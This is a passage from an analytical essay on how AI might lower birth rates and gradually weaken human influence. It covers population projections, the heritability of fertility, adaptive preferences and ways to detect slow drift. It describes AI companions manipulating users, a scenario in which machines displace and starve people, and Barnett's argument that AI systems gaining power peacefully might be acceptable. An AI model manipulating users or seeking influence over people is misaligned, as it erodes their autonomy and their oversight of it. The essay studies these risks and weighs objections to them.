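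AI that let a mother do more of a demanding job from home, or in fewer hours, would also help. In Goldin's terms, it would raise the pay she could earn if the father didn't do his share. If the easier job paid $70,000 instead of $50,000, the woman in the example above would risk losing $12,000 rather than $18,000 and would have the child, and her best possible pay wouldn't fall. So far, though, there is little sign that AI gives people more time for one another. When Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up AI for two weeks, they didn't work detectably longer hours, and they saw more people.

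Some childlessness is medical, and AI might help there too. Embryologists already use AI to choose which embryo to transfer during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In a randomised trial of 1,066 patients, published by Peter Illingworth and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, 46.5% of patients became pregnant when AI chose the embryo, compared with 48.2% when embryologists chose. The AI was about ten times faster, but the trial did not show that its choices were as good. Only about one American baby in forty is born after IVF. Even if AI raised the number of such births by a fifth, total births would rise by about 0.5%, taking a fertility rate of 1.6 to about 1.61. The effect would be larger if AI made treatment cheap enough for many more people to try it.

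Developers could also design AI companions that help people build relationships with each other. Zhang and colleagues suggest companions that join users and their partners, family or friends to help them talk or do things together. A matchmaking system might introduce compatible people or help a nervous man practise asking someone out, producing couples who would otherwise never have got together. Companies that earn money from the time users spend with the AI have little reason to build such systems.

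Full automation could raise births the most. People living on dividends and state payments would lose no wages by looking after a child, so for the couple in the example, the cost of a child would fall from $20,000 to the $10,000 they spend in cash. The economic model predicts that they would want more children if their income held up. In the imagined country, people live this way two generations on. If women there still had 1.4 children each, lost wages couldn't be the reason, and changed tastes or norms would become a much more likely explanation.

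## How fast could human numbers fall, and would the fall correct itself?

With a total fertility rate of 1.4, as in the imagined country, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. If generations are 30 years apart, a century contains about 3.3 of them, and yearly births fall to 26% of their old level. For any fertility rate F and number of years t, the share of births that remains is

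(F / 2.1)^(t / 30)

| Total fertility rate | Births left after 100 years | Time for births to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 60% | 135 years |
| 1.6 | 40% | 76 years |
| 1.4 | 26% | 51 years |
| 1.2 | 15% | 37 years |
| 0.8 | 4% | 22 years |

Rates like these already exist. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.8 for Mexico and 1.2 for East Asia as a whole, and Aris reports around 0.8 for South Korea. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out that a small change can shift the rate a lot because children come in whole numbers. If half of all women had one child fewer, a rate of 1.8 would become 1.3, and births would halve every 43 years instead of every 135.

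Population falls later than births do because most people alive now will still be alive in thirty years, and past growth has left the world with many young adults who have yet to start families. The UN Population Division's latest edition of *World Population Prospects* (2024) projects that population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier.

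Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak by about 2056, at only about 9 billion. According to Aris, 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million (9.3%) fewer births than the UN had projected. But even if Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, more people will be alive in thirty years than today.

### After the peak

Most projections stop at 2100, before much of the fall has happened. Spears and colleagues extended the UN's projections by assuming that every country's fertility rate then moves gradually to the same level. If that level is 1.4, world population drops to 1 billion in 2370, and yearly births drop from about 135 million in 2022 to 1 million in 2495. About 120 billion people have been born so far. If fertility stayed below replacement for good, the total would never pass about 150 billion, so roughly four-fifths of all births would already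 have happened.

IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a newer study by the demographer Samir KC. In its central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman, and the population in 2300 is about 4.2 billion, 58% less than in 2100. Across KC's four scenarios, the largest population in 2100 is 1.6 times the smallest. By 2300 it is 16 times the smallest, with a range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. KC calculated these populations from assumed fertility rates, which nobody can forecast so far ahead.

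If fertility recovered later, population would stop falling but would not return to its earlier size. Spears and colleagues calculated where population would settle if fertility began returning to replacement at different dates. If the return started in 2125, population would settle at around 8 billion. If it started in 2175 after a period of very low fertility, population would settle at 2 to 4 billion. In their main case, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller, and a 30-year delay makes it 19% smaller.

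So far there is no sign of such a recovery. Spears and colleagues report that among women born since 1950, completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries and has not since risen to 2 in any of them. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, add that policies to encourage births can change annual figures a lot without much changing how many children women have over their lives. They conclude that persistently low fertility is likely. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick agree that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1.

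### Will large families take over?

Natural selection might push it back, since large families should become more common if children resemble their parents.

Collins and Page (2018) built this idea into the UN's forecasting method in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. Studies of twins and families in modern societies mostly put the heritability of fertility between 0.2 and 0.4. Fertility can be inherited through several traits, such as a liking for children or a personality that attracts a partner.

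Suppose that three women have no children, two children and four children. They average two, but their six children grow up in families with an average of 3.3, because four of the six belong to the largest family. If 30% of the gap between 3.3 and 2 passes to the next generation, that generation will average 2.4 children. Collins and Page use the same rule:

next generation's fertility = f + h² × (θ − f)

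Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the family a child grows up in, and h² is the heritability, which they set at 0.3. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that random, independent events produce. θ is then one more than f, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, whatever its level. A country at 1.4 children per woman would return to 2.1 in about 70 years, and under this rule its fertility would keep rising after that.

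With this change, the projected world fertility rate at the end of the century is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and the projected population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Europe's projected fertility rate is 2.46 instead of 1.83.

These forecasts have not done well so far. The rule implies fertility in rich countries should rise by about 0.05 every five years, but the European Union's rate was at a record low in 2024. The UN now projects about a billion fewer people in 2100 than the baseline that Collins and Page thought too low. Some of their evidence is also less direct than it looks. They cite a study of Danes born in 1968 and 1969 in which the 8.8% with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the births. The study counted births only up to 1994, when these people were about 25, so it may partly show that people from large families have children earlier.

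Collins and Page say that their forecast assumes no new shocks or ways of life that reduce fertility. They list robotics and AI, new reproductive medicine, and virtual reality "so attractive that it changes the nature and level of human interaction" among the changes that could upset it. As Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* notes, they also assume that fertility would otherwise soon stop falling near replacement. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, Page accepted that it was fair to ask whether fertility would rebound above replacement, and described heritability as a force acting against the decline. That claim is easier to defend than the forecast, because heritability can add 0.3 children per generation while cultural change still lowers fertility overall by removing half a child in twenty years.

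### When children leave the group

Selection could also work through groups. Suppose that 1% of people belong to a community that doubles in size each generation, with about 4.2 children per woman, while the other 99% shrink by a third. The community then triples relative to everyone else each generation. The two groups are equal in size when 3ⁿ = 99, after about 4.2 generations, or 125 years. Total births fall to 68% of their starting level after one generation, then to 48%, 37% and 36% over the next three. They then rise and exceed their starting level by the seventh generation.

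In this example, the recovery is barely noticeable at first. After one generation, the community makes up only 3% of births, and the overall fertility rate has risen from 1.43 to 1.48. The lack of a rebound in 27 countries over a few decades is therefore good evidence against a steady rise of 0.3 per generation, but weak evidence against a slow recovery in which small, high-fertility groups gradually become most of the population.

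A group can also lose its high fertility. Spears and colleagues cite Arenberg and colleagues, who pooled surveys from many countries and found falling fertility in essentially every population and sub-population, including sixteen groups within India. If fertility falls below replacement even in the groups with the largest families, selection only determines which group shrinks most slowly.

But a group with large families can stop growing even if its members go on having them, because some of their children leave. Let k be the number of times larger each generation of children is than their parents' generation, and r the share of those children who stay and raise families of the same size. The group grows only if

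k × r > 1

It isn't enough for children to tend to resemble their parents. In the example, k is 2. If half the children leave for the majority's way of life, k × r is exactly 1 and the community stops growing. Each generation of leavers adds a few people to the majority, so total births don't fall to zero, but they level out at about 4% of where they began. The results for other values are:

| Share of the community's children who stay | Lowest level of total births | When births regain their starting level |
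|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36%, in generation 4 | Generation 7 (about 210 years) |
| 80% | 28%, in generation 5 | Generation 9 (about 270 years) |
| 60% | 15%, in generation 8 | Generation 21 (about 630 years) |
| 50% | Levels out near 4% | Never |
| 40% | Falls towards zero | Never |

Real groups lose members. In the US National Survey of Family Growth, the share of Americans who said they were religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, even though religious Americans have more children.

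Galiani and Sosa, in *Composition Beats Collapse*, are more optimistic. They simulated groups that differ in fertility and in retention, the share of children who stay in the group. Groups high in both, led by religious communities, gain share until the whole population grows. In their simulation of ten generations, Muslims become the world's largest religious tradition. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), a blog, criticises their American results, in which the population grows if they divide it by religion but shrinks if they divide it by race. Some difference is reasonable, since religion may separate large families from small ones better than race does. But Galiani and Sosa also used 2023 fertility rates for race, while for religion they used completed fertility, which reflects earlier years when births were higher. On that measure, Mormons averaged 3.4 children and Muslims 2.4. The model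 shows that a few groups could reverse the overall decline, but the data don't establish that any of them will continue to have large families and retain their children as members.

AI could change retention faster than it could change anything else in this calculation. Teenagers in a strict community have usually needed to meet outsiders, or at least find their books, to learn how else they might live. Now they can ask a chatbot as many questions as they like, in private and at any hour. An AI tutor that taught the community's own values could instead help the community keep more of its teenagers. Either change could happen within one cohort of teenagers. If retention fell from 80% to 60%, women in the example would need to have 5.6 children each instead of 4.2 for the community to grow as fast as before.

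People who leave a religious community take their genes with them, so if a strong liking for children is partly genetic, it could spread among leavers too. But the traits that lead to large families depend on the surroundings. In one Danish study that Collins and Page cite, the heritability of women's fertility was near zero before birth rates began to fall and between 0.4 and 0.5 during the fall. If AI companions became common, selection might favour people who find them dull, a trait that has not affected family size until now. That trait would take generations to become common, and the companions would keep changing in the meantime.

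### Generations and months

AI changes much faster than populations do. Developers replace their leading models within months, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in about a year. Babies born now will be about 30 before their choices about having children have much effect on the birth rate.

If the share of work that needs people fell by 10% a year, it would halve in under seven years and be down to about 4% of its starting level after thirty. Over the same period, a fertility rate of 1.4 would reduce yearly births by a third, and that drop would have barely begun to affect the number of adults. A strike by the bus drivers in the earlier example would lose nearly all its power while there were still about as many drivers as before. The 10% is invented, but AI would have to spread very slowly for falling births to reduce people's influence faster than AI does.

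People could therefore lose their influence long before low numbers mattered, while the world had more people than it does today. This could happen even if birth rates recovered, because a community that doubled every generation would gain little from its numbers if neither employers nor governments needed its members.

Low fertility could matter sooner mainly through ageing. The UN expects people aged 65 or older to outnumber children under 18 by 2080. In Spears and colleagues' scenario with a fertility rate of 1.2, there would eventually be about 1.5 people over 65 for each adult of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. A country like that would have strong reasons to hand care, tax work and much of its administration to AI systems, and few young people who could do these jobs if it later reversed that decision.

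The process could also run in reverse, with people losing influence first and dying as a result. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Critch and Tsimerman (2025), describes a scenario in which robots take almost all jobs from 2030 and then outnumber people among consumers and voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve within a few years. The population in this scenario falls much faster than it would if people simply stopped having children.

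### Longer lives and new ways to have children

Unless people almost stopped dying, longer lives would delay the fall in population but not prevent it while birth rates stayed low. Spears and colleagues raised life expectancy from 100 to 120 in their projections and got very similar results, because most of the extra years came after childbearing age. In a simple model with a fertility rate of 1.4 in which everyone lives to exactly 80, extending all lives to 160 would postpone each stage of the fall by about a century.

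It would matter more if people could have children for longer. Some women who put off having a child at 30 find at 42 that they can't have one. Medicine that kept eggs healthy, or made new ones from other cells, could let some of them have a child at 50, which would raise completed fertility without anyone wanting more children.

Artificial wombs could separate births from parents' wishes altogether. A government worried about its tax base could have children gestated by machines and raised largely by AI systems. This would restore the population, but these children might learn most of their values from whoever trained the systems, so human influence could still fall further.

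### Is low fertility an extinction risk?

Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that low fertility threatens the long-term future because a small population is more vulnerable. They think a flourishing far future depends on a complex world economy lasting through the next few centuries, and on having enough people to survive a disaster that could wipe out a smaller population. On this view, low fertility could contribute to extinction without being the only cause.

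Extinction from low births alone would take far longer. In the projection with a fertility rate of 1.4, there are a million births a year in 2495. If the same decline continued, there would still be about 1,000 a year around the year 3000. Critics of the extinction argument say that today's trends would have to last nearly a thousand years while everything else about society changed. No group could be an exception, because any group that kept k × r above 1 for long enough would eventually repopulate the world. Galiani and Sosa therefore think extinction is unlikely even if fertility stays below replacement in every country.

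People who take the risk seriously answer that some groups may remain an exception to the decline, but that this isn't guaranteed, since fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too. They add that we shouldn't dismiss a danger only because the trend behind it might change. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain of a rebound, but it doesn't make extinction probable. A birth rate that would eventually end the species if it never changed isn't evidence that it won't change.

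The slowness also affects how urgent the problem is. Critch and Tsimerman left declining birth rates out of their survey of how AI could cause human extinction, reasoning that mass killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologise in case the omission is a "conceptual or moral failing".

AI makes it harder to settle whether a smaller population would be more vulnerable. A few tens of millions of people probably couldn't run today's chip factories, power grids and drug industry by themselves, so a shrinking population might lose the technology that protects it from plagues and famines. AI systems could keep these industries running with hardly any human workers, which would make a small population much safer from ordinary disasters. But that population would be unable to feed or defend itself if the systems stopped serving it.

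## Is it a loss if people come to want it?

Suppose a poll in the imagined country finds that nine in ten people are content. They are fond of their AI companions, don't want bigger families, and have always found council meetings dull. Their great-grandparents would have been appalled. The country has lost a great deal judged by the great-grandparents' preferences, but nothing judged by the preferences of the people who live there now.

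Neither people's old preferences nor their new ones provide a neutral standard for judging whether a change was a loss. If we always judged by the old preferences, no change in them could count as an improvement, including the change that led people to accept women practising law. Judging only by the new ones would make any deep enough change count as harmless, even one that a company caused in order to sell subscriptions. Carroll and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared eight rules for deciding which of a user's preferences an AI system should serve.

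In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology to argue that people have no original preferences from before anyone influenced them, which would have helped us judge whether a later change is a loss. People work out what they want by acting, using tools and watching others. Even the wording of a question can change their answer. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. The great-grandparents' wishes were shaped by other people too, perhaps by their parents and priest.

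People's approval after a change isn't a reliable test either. People tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if they had no firm preference before. A woman who tried an AI companion on a whim might recommend it a year later partly because she chose it.

Kanwal and Tran point out that preferences have layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's identity and values. This makes some changes easier to judge. If a video app keeps Tom up until two in the morning watching celebrity feuds while he still wants to play well in his band, he is worse off by his own present standards. The change is harder to judge if he no longer cares about the band.

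### Counting only what people want now

On the simplest view, only present wishes count, so a Tom who no longer cares has lost nothing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), calls this subjective welfarism. She rejects it but thinks its starting point, respect for people and their choices, is important. Its defenders can add that adults usually know their own lives better than an official does, and that those who sort other people's wishes into genuine and false ones have often wanted something from them. Unlike the great-grandparents, who are dead, people living now can be disappointed.

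Most defenders add that the wishes must be informed. Nussbaum discusses a proposal by the philosopher Richard Brandt to count only desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated reflection on the facts without pressure. Brandt's example was a man who grew up poor in the Depression, became wealthy, and still ate stale bread and bought second-hand clothes. Brandt thought the man's exaggerated desire to save would weaken once he understood where it came from. Nussbaum objects that nobody can call a desire exaggerated without already having a view about how much saving is sensible. A preference for an AI partner raises the same problem. It might survive reflection on every fact about loneliness, and a critic who still objected would be objecting to something other than the person's ignorance.

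For years, the legal scholar Richard Posner judged laws by how well they satisfied people's preferences. He later concluded that this standard seemed to allow far too much, including enforcing contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. A country that permanently handed over its decisions would be making a similar agreement.

### The fox and the grapes

In a fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) to ask why we should measure justice by whether people's wishes are satisfied if those wishes have adjusted to what people can get. By that measure, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

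The economist Amartya Sen found a human example in a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, carried out the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6% called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, though they were a particularly deprived group. Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had not thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme taught them about health. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity from the local government and didn't want to go back to their old way of life.

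But adjusting to what is possible is often sensible. A child who wants to fly like a bird gives up the idea, and a short man stops hoping to be a basketball star. Elster's account would count both as sour grapes, so Nussbaum thinks it needs a list of things that people have a right to, such as health, education and safety from violence. Only giving up something on the list would then be a reason for concern. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) instead argues that many of these preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad.

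Marta would fit this theory well if years of high rent led her to say that she had never wanted a child. Tom fits it badly, because nobody took anything away from him; he gained new options and preferred them. Most of the changes that AI might bring are like Tom's at first, since an AI companion adds an option. The theory becomes relevant later if so many people stay in with their companions that the others have nobody to go out with and learn to like staying in.

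Elster suggested that reversibility could separate adaptation from learning. Someone who prefers the city when living in the city and the country when living in the country has adapted, whereas someone who has learned something tends not to change back. This test can mislead, because a change can also last without any learning. The teenagers in Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model stay on their phones after the price goes back up only because their friends are still on theirs.

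### Women's freedom and the charge of paternalism

Many women have fewer children because they gained the freedom to, and any account of loss also has to allow for that. If a woman with no schooling, no contraception and no income of her own said that she wanted eight children, her wish was about as poor a guide to her interests as the Bengal widows' reports were to their health. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one" and used women's education to that end. Treating the old family size as healthy and every later fall as damage would be like taking the widows' silence as a sign of good health. But not every fall is a gain, because someone like Marta, who wants a child and can't afford one, hasn't become freer.

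The idea of adaptive preferences is therefore useful to feminists, but a government that wants more babies could use it too. Officials could dismiss young women's wish for small families as a deformed preference produced by phones and bad examples. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns more generally that the stricter the conditions a desire must meet before it counts, the easier it becomes to override what people actually want.

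Nussbaum answers that a state should guarantee capabilities, meaning real opportunities, and leave people to decide whether to use them. For example, a woman should be able to choose whether to have children. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that this avoids forcing anyone, but argues that it fails to show a second form of respect, because a state with an official list of central goods refuses to recognise the value of preferences that conflict with the list. Someone who was happy without close human friends could live as he liked, but his government would officially regard his preference as a defect, which is a real harm, though a much smaller one than compulsion.

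### How the preference came about

Another approach is to judge preferences by how people came to have them, whatever the preferences are for. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011) says that people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. This requires that they be disposed to endorse their values if they reflect on them, and that nothing undermine their independence while they reflect.

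The fact that people endorse their new preferences doesn't prove they have lost nothing, as an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman shows. A wife who has learned to value obedience doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she were the kind of woman who did. On reflection she would side with obedience, yet most of us would trust her dislike of the dishes more, because we suspect that her upbringing gave her the wish to obey.

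Colburn therefore looks for covert influence, which he defines as an influence that could not explain the preference if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema makes a woman want ice cream by flashing pictures of it on the screen too fast for her to notice. She thinks she wants it because it is delicious. If she learns about the pictures, she will either stop wanting ice cream or find her own reasons for wanting it, and either way the pictures will no longer explain her preference. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he only thinks so because they are out of reach. The test doesn't rule out every preference that people form without thinking, such as wanting dinner. It also allows the preferences of someone who knows she can't have one kind of life and deliberately learns to enjoy another.

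We could apply this test by telling Tom that the app showed him feuds because people who like them watch for twice as long. If he is disgusted and goes back to concerts, the app's influence was covert. But he may say that he already knew and likes feuds anyway. Much of AI's influence could be open in this way. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment knew that they were talking to a machine, but a month of talking to a warm one still increased their interest in AI companionship.

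The idea of manipulation has a similar gap. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are hard to miss. An AI companion that sulked whenever its user went out would be manipulating him openly. Other philosophers count careless influence as manipulation, which would also cover a company that openly changed people's tastes without caring whether the change was good for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many ethicists think manipulation is harmful in itself because it takes away people's control over their own behaviour, but it remains difficult to distinguish from legitimate influence.

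A company might reply that every design influences people somehow, so it might as well choose the profitable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded train to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Some deliberate influence is acceptable, though. Schools teach children to be fair, and health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Both can usually explain openly what they are doing without spoiling the effect.

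*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for some purpose, with philosophical inquiry, which it presents as the one general model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. If Nicola asked a chatbot that practised philosophical inquiry whether to have a baby, it would help her work out what she thought, perhaps by asking questions, and it would have no answer to steer her towards. That would protect her, but it wouldn't stop a gradual change in what everyone around her considered normal, which nobody in particular would have caused or could be questioned about.

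### Contented people who no longer govern

A society can lose the ability to choose its goals together without any individual feeling deprived. A resident of the imagined country may personally have lost very little, since her vote never decided an election and the AI system's bus timetable is better than the old one. But she and her neighbours used to be able to decide together what kind of town they wanted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset goals.

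Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes an argument that machines will come to rule people, who will accept it for cheaper food and clothing, and that "slaves are tolerably happy if they have good masters." *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) likewise imagines "happy slaves" who let an AI system choose their dinner, their partners and their votes, and argues that citizens without autonomy can't vote freely. Servants with a good master depend on him staying good. Citizens can question an official whose decision they dislike and hold him to account, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for people to review, and that any review may itself rely on AI.

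Delegation isn't always a loss, though, because people can keep the power to change the rules, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. A town that could take back control of its bus timetable but chose not to would still be governing itself.

Handing over power permanently is different, because it also binds people not yet born, who never agreed to it. The view that only present wishes count is hard to apply to them, since they have no wishes yet and the AI systems will help form the ones they later have.

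### Could a peaceful loss of power be good?

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, raised this possibility in a January 2025 comment on the summary that Kulveit and colleagues posted online. The industrial revolution cost the aristocracy much of its influence, and few people now regret it. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become poorer, because the economy was growing, and most other people became better off. Barnett thinks that people and AI systems could also both gain from trade, even if their goals differ. He adds that AI systems may have interests that matter morally. If so, letting them gain influence peacefully and lawfully might be like letting children grow up.

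Like Davidson, Barnett expects people to have property to live on and trade with once their work is worth little. One commenter doubted that this would last if AI systems earned higher returns. Suppose that people and AI systems start with equal wealth and reinvest all their returns, with people earning 5% a year and AI systems 10%. After fifty years people are more than eleven times richer, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 50% to about 9%. Barnett would point to the elevenfold gain, but his critics would ask what happens if AI owners bid up the price of farmland twentyfold, since people could then buy less of it than when they started.

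The comparison depends heavily on who gains. Aristocrats lost power to people who had been wrongly shut out of it, and those people enjoyed the results. If AI systems feel nothing, no one benefits in that way from a transfer of power to them. If they do have experiences and interests, Barnett's argument is much stronger, and a preference for permanent human control would need a better defence than loyalty to our own species. Even then, people would need some assurance that they would be treated decently. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, uses the same history as a warning in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He says the English aristocracy had land and connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

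### Choosing to dwindle

If the human population shrank because people preferred small families, nobody would have killed them or stopped them from having children. Whether that would be bad depends partly on whether we are judging the process of dying out or the later state in which nobody is left.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. On such a view, if everybody freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered for it, there would be nothing to regret. The philosopher Jan Narveson accepted this and concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. A real decline would probably still cause harm that these views count. The last generations would grow old with few people to look after them, and many might despair at knowing they were the last.

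On further-loss views, an empty world would also be a loss in itself, however gently it came about. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with some people being celibate but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". One reason is that so many good lives would never be lived. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if the population held steady and humanity lasted another ten million years. Spears and colleagues project that only about 30 billion more would be born if fertility stayed permanently low. Another reason, which the philosopher Samuel Scheffler emphasises, is that music, friendship, jokes and much else that people value would disappear along with humanity.

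These reasons have different implications for a population that shrinks and then levels off. Someone who values the total number of good lives would count every person not born as a loss, even when just one couple has a small family. Scheffler's reason gives little cause for concern about a world of one billion people that has plenty of music.

Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without people, usually because of the suffering that life involves. Most of them still oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar would welcome extinction, but only if it happened because everyone chose not to have children, which Sidgwick called a crime.

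How people came to choose childlessness also matters. If an AI system persuaded everyone with honest and sound arguments, an equivalence view would give no grounds for objection. But if it manipulated them into that choice, it would have wronged every one of them, whatever one thinks about an empty world.

None of these views implies that a particular woman ought to have a child. Someone can think that humanity's survival matters enormously and also that forcing women to bear children would be terribly wrong. One woman's decision has almost no effect on whether the species survives, but it greatly affects her own life. A further-loss view therefore gives a government a reason to make it easier to have children, but it doesn't justify making it harder to avoid having them.

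### Three cases

The tests give these verdicts on a fall in unintended teenage births, a man who prefers an AI partner, and a society that has handed its decisions to AI and likes the result:

| Test | Fewer unintended teenage births | A man with an AI partner | A society that likes being run by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present wishes | A gain | No loss | No loss |
| Adaptive preferences | A gain | A loss if he gave up on people because he had no chance with them | A loss if people approve because they have no workable alternative |
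| How the preference arose | A gain if the girls had more control | A loss if it depends on something he couldn't know about | A loss if the AI systems manufactured the approval |
| Collective self-government | No objection | No objection to one such man | A loss unless people can take the decisions back |

The fall in teenage births causes the least disagreement, because a girl who didn't want a baby at sixteen and didn't have one got what she wanted by any standard. In Marginal Revolution's *New paper on the iPhone and fertility*, Tyler Cowen says that how far we should want teenage births to fall is an interesting and difficult question. Some teenagers do want children, and someone who values the total number of good lives would count it as a loss if the missing births were never made up later. The cause of the fall also matters, since girls who avoided pregnancy only because they had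 no one to see lost company without gaining any control over whether they became pregnant.

The man with an AI partner, whom we can call Erik, is harder to judge. If he turned to an AI after ten years of rejection, his preference looks like the fox's. One test is whether he would leave the AI for a woman who loved him. But he may already have thought about this and decided he is content with second best, which would satisfy Bruckner. If the AI had quietly discouraged him from answering his friends' messages, Colburn would object, however happy Erik was. Nobody should take the AI away from him without a much better reason than distaste. A million Eriks would raise a further problem. Even if all of them were satisfied, other people could be lonelier, because there would be fewer possible partners for those who wanted a person.

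The tests give the most conflicting results for the contented society. Its approval is weak evidence because, as Nussbaum argues, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, institutions help to create people's preferences, so those preferences can't justify the institutions. If AI systems draft the policies, teach the children and summarise the news, a 90% approval rating may partly reflect the systems' own influence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes asking instead whether people have real options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and share in governing the systems that shape their choices. The imagined country would do badly on several of these, since no one there could work out the cost of a bus contract without AI.

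Even someone who thinks only wishes matter has a reason to preserve such powers, because wishes change, and people who can't act on their new ones will be frustrated. The positions differ on a country whose people understand the systems, argue about them for ten years with no one manipulating them, and then vote by a large majority to hand over every public decision permanently. Barnett could call that a peaceful and lawful transfer, and nothing in it would count as covert under Colburn's test. Someone who values self-government would say the voters had the right to give up their own share of power but not their grandchildren's.

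## How could slow drift be detected?

Nine in ten people in the imagined country are content, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem. Researchers trying to learn whether people there had lost influence or had come to want different things would face four obstacles.

People judge change against the world they grew up in. Suppose each generation spends 15% less time with friends than its parents did at the same age. Each generation sees only a modest decline, but after five generations, time with friends has fallen by more than half.

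People's survey answers also depend on what they want. A resident who rated her say in town affairs at 4 out of 10 may rate it at 8 after she stops caring about the buses, even if the council now listens to her less. Sahoo thinks this problem is general, because people judge the economy and the state by values they get from their culture.

Soon there will be hardly anyone unaffected by AI to compare its users with. People who never use a chatbot still read AI-written text and have friends who ask ChatGPT for advice. The share of European Union firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in *The Agentic Economy* (2026). People who avoid AI altogether, such as members of strict religious communities, differ from everyone else in many other ways.

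Finally, birth rates change years after whatever caused the change. Developers will have replaced today's AI companions many times before the teenagers who now use them reach the usual age for having a first child.

### How many births would it take?

Imagine two equally large groups of women, one with AI companions and one without, and suppose that the companions reduce births by 1%. The number of births in each group also varies by chance. If births are independent of one another, the standard error of a count of N births, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is about √N. For the difference between two such counts it is about √(2N). Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously, so they need

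0.01 × N = 2 × √(2N)

which gives N = 8 / 0.01² = 80,000 births in each group. For any other proportional difference d, the number is 8 / d²:

| Difference in births | Births needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 |
| 5% | 3,200 |
| 1% | 80,000 |
| 0.5% | 320,000 |

American women aged 15 to 44 have about 54 births per 1,000 a year, so a study would have to follow about 1.5 million women in each group for a year to record 80,000 births per group. Even then, a real 1% effect would pass the test only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. A study would need about 157,000 births in each group for the effect to have an 80% chance of passing.

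A large country has enough births to detect a 1% difference. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. If half were born in places where people use AI a lot and half in places where they use it little, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.1%. But a difference could have causes other than AI, because places with heavy AI use may also have higher rents, more graduates and later marriages. This confounding is usually a harder problem than sample size, because more data makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Confounding was also the critics' main objection to the iPhone study.

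Statistical adjustments often fail to remove bias from non-experimental estimates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from internet companies and universities agreed on at a workshop. It cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, which randomly assigned listeners to different amounts of advertising. Researchers could therefore compare the true effects with estimates from non-experimental methods. Even with detailed controls and repeated observations of the same people, those estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Adjustments may work even less well for demographers, who know far less about why a couple has no child than a company knows about its listeners' habits.

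### Ten measures

No single number can separate all these possibilities, but several imperfect ones with different weaknesses can check each other.

| Measure | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of income | Whether the economy still pays people | People can own the income while AI systems decide how to use it |
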